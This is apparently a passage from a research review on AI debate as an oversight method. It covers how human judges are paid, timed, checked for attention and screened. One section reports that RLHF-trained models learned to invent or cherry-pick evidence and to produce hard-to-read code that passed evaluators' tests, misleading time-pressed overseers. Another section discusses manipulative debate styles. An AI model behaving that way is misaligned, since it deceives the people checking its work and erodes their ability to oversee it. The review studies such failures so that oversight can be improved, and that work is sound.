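If researchers did pay judges by score, the choice of rule would greatly affect how much work is worthwhile for a judge. Suppose each rule pays a judge at most *b*. An accuracy bonus pays *b* or nothing. The quadratic rule pays *b* times the quadratic score. The logarithmic rule has no lowest score, so for this comparison judges may report only probabilities between 1% and 99%, and the payment runs from zero for the worst possible score to *b* for the best.

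| Payment rule | Expected pay for an undecided judge | Gain from moving from 50% to 80% | Gain from evidence that moves 80% to 70% or 90% | Gain from evidence that could overturn 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus | 0.50*b* | 0.30*b* | 0 | 0.075*b* |
| Quadratic rule | 0.75*b* | 0.09*b* | 0.01*b* | 0.068*b* |
| Logarithmic rule, 1% to 99% | 0.85*b* | 0.04*b* | 0.007*b* | 0.041*b* |

With a maximum of fifty cents, a judge who expects to go from undecided to 80% sure gains 15 cents under the accuracy bonus. At $18 an hour, that pays for 30 seconds of reading. Under the quadratic rule she gains 4.5 cents, which pays for 9 seconds. The scoring rules offer less because they pay most of the maximum even to a judge who reads nothing. Under the quadratic rule, she collects three-quarters of it by reporting 50%, so only a quarter is left to reward what she learns.

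Under the quadratic rule, the value of evidence is *b* times the average squared movement in the judge's belief. Moving 30 points gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and moving 10 points either way gives 0.01. Small movements are worth very little, though still more than under the accuracy bonus. The last column describes a speech with a three-in-four chance of raising a judge from 80% to 95% and a one-in-four chance of dropping her to 35%, as a successful rebuttal might. This speech is worth nearly the same under both rules. An accuracy bonus therefore gives a judge who leans one way a reason to read on, provided she thinks the speech might change her mind.

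In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) worked out which rule gives the strongest incentive when payments have a fixed upper and lower limit and a person decides once whether to seek information. The best rule is a bet on whether the truth lies above or below what she would have guessed beforehand. For a judge who starts at 50%, this is the accuracy bonus. They also proved that if the best rule makes learning worth a fraction *c* of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule may make it worth as little as *c*². The first gain in the table is this worst case, with 0.30 under the accuracy bonus and 0.09 under the quadratic rule. Researchers who want both a strong incentive and an honest probability can combine the two rules. If nine-tenths of the money goes on an accuracy bonus and one-tenth on the quadratic rule, the move from 50% to 80% is worth 0.279*b*, and the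 judge maximizes her expected payment only by reporting honestly.

For a judge who already leans towards one answer, the best bet has different odds. Suppose she is 80% sure of A, and researchers could offer her a choice between 25 cents if A is correct and $1 if B is. Each bet is then worth 20 cents to her. If the next speech takes her to 90%, the first bet is worth 22.5 cents, and if it takes her to 70%, the second is worth 30 cents. If these two shifts are equally likely, hearing the speech raises her expected payment by 6.25 cents of the $1 maximum, compared with one cent under the quadratic rule and nothing under the accuracy bonus.

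To set these odds, researchers need to know what the judge believes before she reads the speech. If they ask her, she can misstate her belief to get a better bet. They could instead use the average belief of earlier judges at the same point in the transcript, but the odds would then suit some judges badly. According to *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023), when people gather information bit by bit, it can help to set the odds away from their starting belief, so that they still have a strong incentive later on. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, show that the familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules are each the best choice in certain settings where researchers know little about what a person might learn.

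A judge who can ask for another round makes a series of decisions, which is closer to the problem that Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) studied in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*. Their forecaster must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Today she can flip it as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip, and she stops when another flip isn't worth the money. A judge facing a turn penalty is in much the same position, but with rounds instead of flips and a penalty of 0.05 points per round instead of the fixed cost.

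The strictly proper rules they consider all lead to accurate forecasts if flips are cheap enough, but some do so for less money. They derive an index that predicts the forecaster's average error under each rule when flips are cheap and the average payment is the same. The index is about 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the quadratic, so the logarithmic rule leads to errors about 7% smaller. The order is reversed in the table above, which holds the maximum payment fixed instead of the average. A laboratory with a total budget should care about the average, but a limit on the largest single payment makes the logarithmic rule unattractive.

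The result also shows that precision increases slowly with pay. After *n* flips, the forecaster's squared error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so one more flip reduces it by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*n*². She stops when that reduction is worth less than the cost of a flip. Paying four times as much for accuracy therefore only doubles the number of flips, and paying sixteen times as much halves her typical error. Debate rounds differ from coin flips because one well-chosen quotation can settle a question at once. But when evidence accumulates gradually, increasing the reward for a correct verdict could be an expensive way to improve verdicts.

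### Practical objections

**Unlimited losses.** Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity, which no one can pay. Michael and colleagues could use the rule safely because their judges were competing only for places on a leaderboard. Researchers paying real money can use the quadratic rule, whose worst score is zero, or restrict reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. The restriction caps the loss at 6.64 points and barely distorts reports, since a judge who is 99.7% sure says 99%. The heavy punishment for confident mistakes may also make people timid, as a forum wiki entry on *scoring rules* suggests. A judge who is 80% sure loses 0.064 points on average by saying 90% but only 0.037 by saying 70%, so if she isn't sure of her own confidence, it is safer to report a lower number. In the leaderboard study's human debates, judges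 were too cautious when their confidence was below 90% and too bold when it was above.

**Tiny penalties for misreporting.** Under the quadratic rule, a judge who is 80% sure and says 90% loses 0.01*b* on average, or five cents when the maximum is $5, so she may not bother to work out exactly how sure she is. This is mostly harmless, because the penalty is small only when her report is close to her real belief. If she is 80% sure and says 20%, she loses 0.36*b*, or $1.80. Errors of a few points don't matter if researchers only need to separate confident verdicts from doubtful ones, but they matter more in a test of calibration or if the probabilities will be used to train a model that predicts human verdicts.

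**Risk aversion.** Proper scoring rules assume that a judge cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example in which she is 75% sure and the quadratic rule pays up to $100. An honest report earns her $93.75 if she's right and $43.75 if she's wrong, an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% earns her $75 whatever happens, and if she dislikes risk enough, she will do that instead. Setting aside payments that don't depend on the report, they prove that essentially one kind of rule stays proper for every degree of risk aversion in their model. That rule is an accuracy bonus, a fixed prize for naming the likelier side. Researchers could adjust the payments to correct for risk aversion if they knew exactly how much a judge dislikes risk, but they rarely will know this.

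Researchers can also use the score as a chance of winning a fixed prize. A judge who reports 75% and turns out to be right gets a 93.75% chance of the prize instead of 93.75% of the money. However cautious she is, she wants the best chance of winning, so she again does best by reporting honestly. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) favours such lotteries because they need no assumption about attitudes to risk, only that the prize is worth the same to her whichever answer proves correct. But she has to combine her doubt about the answer with the odds of the lottery, and economists disagree about whether people do this well enough for the lottery to be an improvement. For debate judges, who might win or lose fifty cents, the added complication is probably a worse problem than risk aversion.

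Ranking judges on a leaderboard costs almost nothing, and many people like to win. But a judge who cares about her rank isn't trying to maximise her average score, so the proof that honest reporting is optimal doesn't apply to her. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the one at 80% wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

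Something similar happens in real contests. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that however many events are scored, the best forecaster can still have a reason to moderate her reports to protect her lead. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if they're uncertain enough about the outcomes and each other's ability.

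The judges in the leaderboard study were probably nearer to that case. They averaged about 22 sessions each, so one wrong verdict at 99% confidence would lower a judge's average by about 0.3, nearly the whole difference in score between human debate and human consultancy. A judge in the middle of the table might still gamble by reporting extreme confidence a few times to reach the top. Such gambling would produce the overconfidence seen above 90%, but people are often overconfident without a leaderboard, and the study had no comparison group without one. It is also unknown whether the leaderboard made anyone read more carefully.

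Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. There are infinitely many possible reports but only as many possible winners as contestants, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery in which a judge's chance of winning depends on how far her score exceeds the average of the others' scores. If two judges had quadratic scores of 0.99 and 0.96, the better one would have a 51.5% chance of the prize. The lottery encourages honesty, but it rewards skill only slightly on any one question. They suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most, which almost certainly picks the best forecaster if there are enough questions. A laboratory using this method would need its judges to assess the same debates. Judges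 in the leaderboard study saw different debates, so their ranks depended partly on which ones they were given.

**Explaining the rule.** A scoring rule is harder to explain than a bonus, because few people have an intuition for logarithms. Judges in the leaderboard study didn't need the formula, because a bar graph showed how their two possible scores changed as they moved their probabilities. They also learned the right answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They were still overconfident when they gave very high probabilities, and they kept going in sessions that were losing them points. A crowd judge with 15 minutes and a single debate has much less chance to learn. Researchers who pay crowd judges by a scoring rule could show them the same kind of graph and tell them that they do best by stating what they believe.

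## Time limits and the length of transcripts

Pay affects how much of a debate a judge chooses to read. Researchers can also control how long she has and how much there is to read. A hard time limit ends the task even if she hasn't finished. A minimum reading time, like the one Liu and colleagues set for each speech, keeps her from moving on too early. A word cap on the debaters keeps the transcript short enough to read in one sitting. Payment per task acts as an unstated time limit because it rewards speed.

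### The 45-second readers

In QuALITY, a question counts as hard if most people answered it wrong under a strict time limit. Pang and colleagues first showed an annotator only the question and its four options. When she pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, during which she could skim it or search for a word. She then had five seconds to choose an answer. Five people answered each question this way. For 3,360 of the 6,737 questions in the final set, most of the five answered wrong.

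Adults silently read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so in 40 seconds they can read about 160 words, or about 3% of a 5,000-word story. The timed annotators were therefore searching the story rather than reading it. They earned $2.25 for ten questions plus 20 cents for each correct answer. Their average bonus was $1.03, so they got about half the questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing.

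A question can be hard in this sense without depending on the whole story. Untimed annotators rated how much of the text each question required, and they chose a third or more for only 26% of hard questions, against 22% of easy ones. For another 55% of hard questions, they thought a long paragraph or two was enough. Most hard questions are therefore hard because the deciding paragraph is difficult to find in a hurry. A debater who has read the story can quote that paragraph, so the dataset is favourable to debate. Questions that require weighing evidence from across a whole text would be a harder test.

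### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. For each answer, the writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three quotations from the story, of up to 250 characters each. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed the entire story and both sides' quotations and arguments. When the timer ran out, this material disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

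In other tasks, judges saw the story and the quotations without the arguments, or only the story. The researchers reported accuracy separately according to whether the wrong answer had misled most of the 45-second readers, had been considered the best distractor by most careful readers, or both.

| What the judge could see | Misled hurried readers only | Best distractor for careful readers only | Both | Median time |
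|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers treat as no clear effect. One explanation they offer is that the two writers worked independently, so neither could point out the flaws in the other's case. Another is that some judges ignored the arguments. About a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had done so because they had come to distrust them. The researchers also worried about the time limit, but accuracy barely changed in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

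That pilot is weaker evidence about time than it looks. If both writers used their full allowance and the average number of quotations, a judge had about 370 words to read, which would take the whole 90 seconds at a normal pace and leave no time for the story. Yet the typical judge finished in 57 seconds. She got 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so if she was right 72% of the time she averaged about 44 cents. To earn at the same rate while using the full 90 seconds, she would have needed 69 cents a task, and the most she could get was 55. As long as more tasks were waiting, she would have earned less per minute by using the extra time, however much her accuracy improved, so she had little use for a longer limit.

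*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) followed up with counter-arguments and a longer time limit. The researchers hired 32 judges through Upwork, tested them with no time limit on the arguments, and kept the best 16. In that trial, those 16 spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 on the replies and 117 once they could open the story. The main experiment allowed five minutes per judgment, which was enough to cover the slower reading times for the opening arguments and the story combined.

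Judges answered once after the first round and again after the second, on a seven-point slider with abstention in the middle. Under the first payment scheme, a judge did best by abstaining if she was less than 60% sure. The researchers found that judges were more confident than expected, so they changed the bonuses to raise that threshold to 75%. The table gives the second judgments.

| Payment scheme | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among those who answered |
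|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Abstain below 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Abstain below 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

None of the differences in accuracy among those who answered was statistically significant. Under the first scheme, accuracy barely changed after the second round. Parrish and colleagues conclude that reading comprehension may be a poor setting for debate, partly because some questions, such as those about a story's mood, have two defensible answers. They leave open whether debate would help with highly technical material.

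In both experiments, judges who saw no arguments still had the debaters' quotations and could open the story with one click. The experiments therefore tested whether written arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations and a searchable text. That is a much narrower question than whether debate helps someone who can't see any of the evidence.

### Why the later successes can't be credited to time

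Within two years, other teams using the same stories reported that debate did help. They had also dropped the short timers, though a great deal else had changed too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data of Khan and colleagues, reports that those judges were told to do their best without a time limit.

| Experiment | Could judges open the story? | Time allowed | Judges | Debate compared with | Accuracy |
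|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Yes | 90 seconds | 194 crowd workers | Quotations alone | 72% against 73% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes | 5 minutes | 16 selected freelancers | Quotations alone | 78% against 81% |
| Michael and colleagues | No | Judge chose when to stop | Mostly student debaters | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | No | No limit | 21 selected from 30 | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |

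Some of the changes look unlikely to explain the reversal. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, so interaction probably wasn't responsible in their study. When language models acted as judges, their accuracy peaked after one or two rounds, and a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* likewise reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates with a model as the judge.

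The 2022 judges already had quotations too. Khan and colleagues' model judges did better with only the quotations than with quotations and arguments together, as in the 2022 experiments. The early and late results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because it is much easier to outperform a judge with a single adviser who may be lying than one with the story and both sides' quotations.

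To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give similar judges the same transcripts under randomly assigned limits, with the same pay per minute. A longer limit may not lead to closer scrutiny. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, a 2026 study of people reviewing AI-made video ads, found that reviewers without automated warnings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, while the majority vote of a group who saw the warnings marked 58%. In unaided reviews lasting at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers still marked only 35%, against 65% for the majority vote on the same ads. This exploratory check compares individuals with a majority vote.

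### What it costs to read a debate

The reading burden is the amount of text a judge must read to reach a verdict and the time needed to read it. The table uses a reading speed of 240 words a minute and values the judge's time at $18 an hour.

| Text | Words | Minutes | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate at the cap used by Carro and colleagues | 600 | 2.5 | $0.75 |
| Debate at the cap used by Khan and colleagues | 900 | 3.75 | $1.13 |
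| Shortest QuALITY texts | 1,500 | 6.25 | $1.88 |
| Longest QuALITY texts | 6,000 | 25 | $7.50 |

At this rate, the maximum of 55 cents per task in the single-turn experiment pays for 110 seconds, enough to read about 440 words, or less than half of a 900-word debate. Judging a debate also takes at least as long as reading it. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours on judgments, and if that covers all 6,476 judgments, each took more than nine minutes on average.

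Reading a 900-word debate instead of a 6,000-word story saves the judge about 21 minutes, but the saving per question shrinks when there are many questions about the same story. Pang and colleagues' untimed annotators read a text once and answered 20 questions about it in 50 to 60 minutes, for an average of $14.63 including bonuses. That is at most three minutes and about 73 cents a question, which is cheaper than reading a separate debate on each. The majority answer of three such readers was right on 89.1% of hard questions, so for a story with many questions, a laboratory could do as well by paying people to read it. Debate saves the most time when each question needs its own large body of evidence, and it is necessary only when people can't use the evidence directly.

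### What word caps leave untested

Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words to keep debate and consultancy equally long and to guard against model judges' preference for long arguments. In a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments tended to win. The team therefore asked for 100 words per argument and rejected any below 70 or above 150.

Human judges also favour longer arguments, at least slightly. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, every ten extra words raised an answer's share of the votes by about 1.2 percentage points, and each extra quotation by 4.2, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. When Liu and colleagues made one side's speeches wordier and gave it an additional supporting reason, judges moved 11 points towards that side. This was the largest of their four estimates, but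 none of the four was statistically significant by itself.

A word cap prevents a debater from winning by writing more. It also removes the conditions that would make judges tire, lose track or skim, so a good result with 900-word transcripts is weak evidence of how judges would do with 9,000 words. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work on questions that require much more evidence, such as scientific questions where debaters cite published research. A cap may also hurt the honest debater more, because a false claim made in one sentence can take a paragraph to refute.

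Short transcripts may still be realistic for some kinds of oversight. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), volunteers reviewed court cases with a 10-minute countdown, although court staff usually spend about four minutes on a case. Four minutes is enough to read 960 words, about the length of one capped debate.

### Evaluators misled against the clock

A time limit matters more when an AI system has learned to exploit the checks that a hurried person makes. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two small language models, one to answer QuALITY questions about stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write computer programs. The 35 Upwork evaluators who judged the answers had three minutes to decide and could consult the story. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could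 run their own tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, model of general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

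Training barely improved the models' correctness. In the first row, evaluators had an error rate above 50%, which is worse than chance. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and faulty programs often passed all the evaluators' tests. The training signal rewarded passing the two simplest tests available. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the model was in effect learning to pass the kind of tests evaluators wrote.

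The evaluators kept up their effort. Those judging stories used their full three minutes before and after training, and those judging programs took slightly longer after it, 558 seconds against 540. They also had a strong incentive to be right, at least for the stories, where a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The payment scheme for programs was less sensible. It paid $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for saying 50%, so an evaluator with no idea could expect $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

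Three minutes is enough to read about 720 words, a small part of most of the stories, so the limit probably contributed to the errors. The researchers didn't vary the limit, so it's unclear how much. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the verdicts used for the first row's training signal came from Khan and colleagues' judges, who had no time limit. The evaluators also had no opponent to expose the invented evidence, which makes the experiment closer to consultancy than to debate.

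### Asking the judge to settle one step

Caps shorten the whole debate, whereas in the original proposal the judge has to settle only the final dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge needs to read. Its measure, "debate query complexity", is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect in the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

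Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose that a long calculation settles the question, and that each step combines two earlier values into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob accepts her work or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, looks up the value Alice gave there and the two values it depends on, and checks that one step. If Alice has been honest, Bob has no error to point to. With *m* steps, identifying one of them takes log₂ *m* bits, so the cost is at most

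$$\log_2 m + 3$$

A calculation with a billion steps needs about 33 bits. The transcript contains a billion values, and the judge ignores nearly all of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any problem an efficient debate can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give the example of a million-bit question that needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question of that length in which every bit matters. The upper limit depends on the calculation, and would be 43 for one with a trillion steps. Both numbers are small, but they don't translate directly into minutes of human work. A disputed claim in a research paper isn't a single bit, and a judge may have to read a good deal of context to understand it. The proof also assumes debaters of unlimited ability,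 so the opposing debater always knows where the mistake is. The researchers list testing the theory on debates between real language models as an open problem.

The judge has more to do when the debaters' abilities are limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is an attempt to find protocols that need few human judgments even then. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob either shows that her case would fail if a few of them were wrong, in which case she loses, or picks one sub-claim to pursue. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim to a fixed depth, and then a person judges the one remaining sub-claim.

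In their example, Alice's claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and she says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she counted and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that doesn't support it. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported her, Bob could have won by pointing out a single error.

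One round is therefore unreliable, and repeating it takes a lot of judging time. With a single layer of sub-claims, ten repetitions catch a false claim about 94% of the time. With three layers, each attempt may have only a 1-in-64 chance of catching it, and reaching 95% takes about 190 attempts. If a person spent one minute on the final sub-claim each time, one question would take over three hours. Checking all 970,299 final sub-claims in a three-layer tree with 99 branches at each point would take far longer. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without some further assumption about how human judgments behave. A laboratory could divide the work among many crowd judges, because none of them would need to read the rest of the debate.

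## Attention checks, screening and excluded judges

A short transcript helps only if the judge reads it, so researchers add attention checks, which are questions or measurements meant to show whether a participant read the material. They usually drop the answers of people who fail. Some of these checks are very easy to pass without reading much. Dropping people also changes the sample, and in some designs this can make debate and consultancy appear to differ when they don't.

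### What each kind of check catches

An instructed-response item is a question that tells people which answer to choose, such as "Select 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading." It catches people who click through a questionnaire without reading it, but not judges who read the questions and skip the speeches, because the answer doesn't depend on the debate.

A content question is about the material the judge has read. Liu and colleagues asked their judges what had happened in the story. In one case the right answer was that a valuable necklace had gone missing, and the wrong options involved a cancelled meeting, a returned item and a written confession. The opening speeches cover the whole case, so a judge could answer after reading one of the six speeches. A question about a detail in the last rebuttal would catch more skimmers, but it would also fail some careful readers with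 poor memories, so the judges who passed would be more able than average as well as more attentive.

A comprehension gate tests whether people understood the instructions, and those who fail can't start the task. Liu and colleagues asked participants for the goal of the study, which was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. Anyone who got this wrong twice left without pay. Some judges who passed still didn't stick to the goal. In 242 written explanations, the researchers found 46 judges looking for clues that weren't in the story and 13 who discussed only how well each side had argued. These counts are approximate, since the two coders agreed on only 84% of the explanations even after discussing their differences.

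A reading-speed filter divides the length of a text by the time a judge spent on it and flags judges who read too fast. Liu and colleagues set their limit at 400 words a minute, the upper end of the typical range for silent reading. This catches people who rush and probably a few who do read that fast. It misses judges who open a speech and then spend two minutes answering messages, because their times look like those of slow, careful readers.

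Researchers who hire judges for weeks can also screen them with a trial, having candidates judge several debates and keeping the best. A trial reveals habits that a single question can't, but it costs more, and candidates may take more care while they know they are being evaluated.

A judge can pass all of these checks and still weigh the arguments badly. One participant in the detective study wrote that there was too little evidence against either of two porters. The participant went with a gut feeling after identifying with one porter's reserved manner, and got the answer wrong.

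### Judges who passed every check

The detective study by Liu and colleagues is a good test of what checks achieve because it combined a gate, a countdown, a content question and a speed filter. It used four stories, each with one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. Each debate had two speeches retelling the facts, two accusations and two rebuttals. In an altered debate, one side's accusation and rebuttal used one of four manipulative styles, such as extra jargon or padding, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The side using the manipulative style accused the real culprit in half of the altered debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

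The researchers tested each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. The results therefore cover only styles that had already worked on at least one model, and these may be more effective than the styles a debater would choose without such a test.

Each participant judged one debate. The countdowns on its speeches were based on a speed of 600 words a minute and totaled 61 to 83 seconds.

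Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished, two for failing the content question and 29 for going faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistered plan didn't include this speed limit, and it mentioned a comprehension check and an attention check without describing either. The limit also fit oddly with the countdown, because a judge who clicked as soon as each speech unlocked was going at 600 words a minute and was bound to be excluded. In the shortest debate, though, waiting another 31 seconds in total would have kept her under the limit, whether or not she spent that time reading.

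The 369 judges who remained were still open to manipulation:

| Who used the manipulative style | Judges | Chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker's share was 17.2 points higher when that side used the manipulative style than when the opponent did. Half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the manipulative side. The first speaker did slightly better in plain debates than with the manipulative style, which doesn't fit the pattern neatly. But only 72 judges saw a plain debate, so the first speaker's share in those debates could easily be off by ten points.

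About 190 of the 369 judges (51.5%) were right, and they did no better in the plain debates. Judges who passed the checks therefore still did only about as well as chance. Even the 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues read this as a bias towards the first speaker, and say they could estimate it cleanly because they had balanced the speaking order. But the side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison is also between two different pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second.

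The language models' verdicts are a partial check on whether the first pair was easier. In the plain debates, the six models were right 5 times out of 12 on the first pair and 8 out of 12 on the second. That makes a real order effect in the human judges more plausible, though the numbers are tiny and people and models may find different stories difficult. Running each story in both orders would distinguish an order effect from a difference in difficulty.

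Asking judges after the verdict whether they noticed manipulation may be a poor way to screen them. When the researchers asked participants whether they had seen biased behaviour, 55% of those in altered debates said yes, as did 49% of those in plain ones. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulative side had voted for it only 48% of the time, against 63% for the others, but someone who has just voted against a side is more likely to call it biased. Those 88 were also about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%).

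### Screening judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues cut their 30 judges to 21 in a test phase before the main experiment. They selected judges for agreeing with the others and for the quality of their written explanations, rather than for the number of correct answers.

They did this to avoid tuning the experiment to the correct answers. A laboratory using debate in practice wouldn't have those answers, so it couldn't screen its judges by correctness on the questions that matter. An experiment that screened judges this way would give debate help that it lacks in real use. Selecting judges on a short run of correct verdicts would also favour some who were lucky.

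Screening judges by how often they agree with each other is reasonable when most judges are right. If judges decide independently and are right 85% of the time, two of them agree on 74.5% of questions, while a judge who guesses agrees with either of them on only 50%. Screening by agreement goes wrong when a persuasive lie fools most judges. If typical judges are right only 40% of the time, they agree with each other on 52% of questions, but a judge who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on only 44%, so screening would drop the best judge. Asking judges to explain their decisions helps, because a reader can see when a dissenter has a good argument.

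After five weeks of trials in which the design changed, the judges worked on 47 questions over four weeks in the main experiment and made 953 judgments. Each protocol had an interactive version and a static version, in which the judge only read a finished transcript. In static consultancy, the language model GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead of the judge.

| What the judge had | Human accuracy | Accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge |
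|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Among human judges, debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. The 60% baseline is a less direct comparison because it came from a separate batch of 24 questions.

The researchers then read the transcripts and explanations behind all 161 wrong verdicts. They blamed inattentiveness, at least in part, for 25% of the mistakes in debate and 11% of those in consultancy. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, so inattentiveness played a part in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies. If those verdicts had all been right, accuracy would have been 91% in debate and about 80% in consultancy. So a better attention check could have improved accuracy only slightly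 among these screened judges. The honest debater's poor choice of evidence contributed to 67% of the mistakes in debate, and 74% of the mistakes in consultancy involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

The written explanations also showed that in about 4% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had argued for one answer and accidentally clicked the other, an error that no attention check would find.

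Researchers can also exclude low-confidence verdicts instead of excluding judges. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy in static debates reached 94% when they counted only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, which were 65% of the total. In the human experiments of Carro and colleagues, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. This approach is sensible when uncertain questions can be sent to someone else, but the higher figure doesn't show how well debate works across all questions. The detective study also suggests that confidence doesn't always track accuracy.

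### When dropping judges biases a comparison

To compare debate with consultancy fairly, researchers first assign judges at random, so that the two groups contain about the same mix of careful and careless people. Dropping judges who then fail a check on the material can make the groups less alike, because the protocol itself may affect who fails.

Suppose that 100 people judge debates and 100 judge consultancies. In each group, 60 are careful and right 75% of the time, and 40 are careless and right 50% of the time, so both protocols have a true accuracy of 65%. The researchers then exclude judges who fail a question about the content. All the careful judges pass. Of the careless ones, 30 pass in consultancy, because they had to exchange messages with the consultant and learned the basics, but only 10 pass in debate, where they scrolled past a transcript. Accuracy among the remaining judges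 is 66.7% in consultancy and 71.4% in debate. The exclusions alone make debate appear almost five points better.

In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warned political scientists against selecting people based on anything the experimental treatment could have affected. The simplest remedy is to check judges' attention before assigning them to groups, for example with questions about a practice debate that everyone reads. If a check has to come later, researchers can report the exclusion rate in each group and the results with and without the dropped judges.

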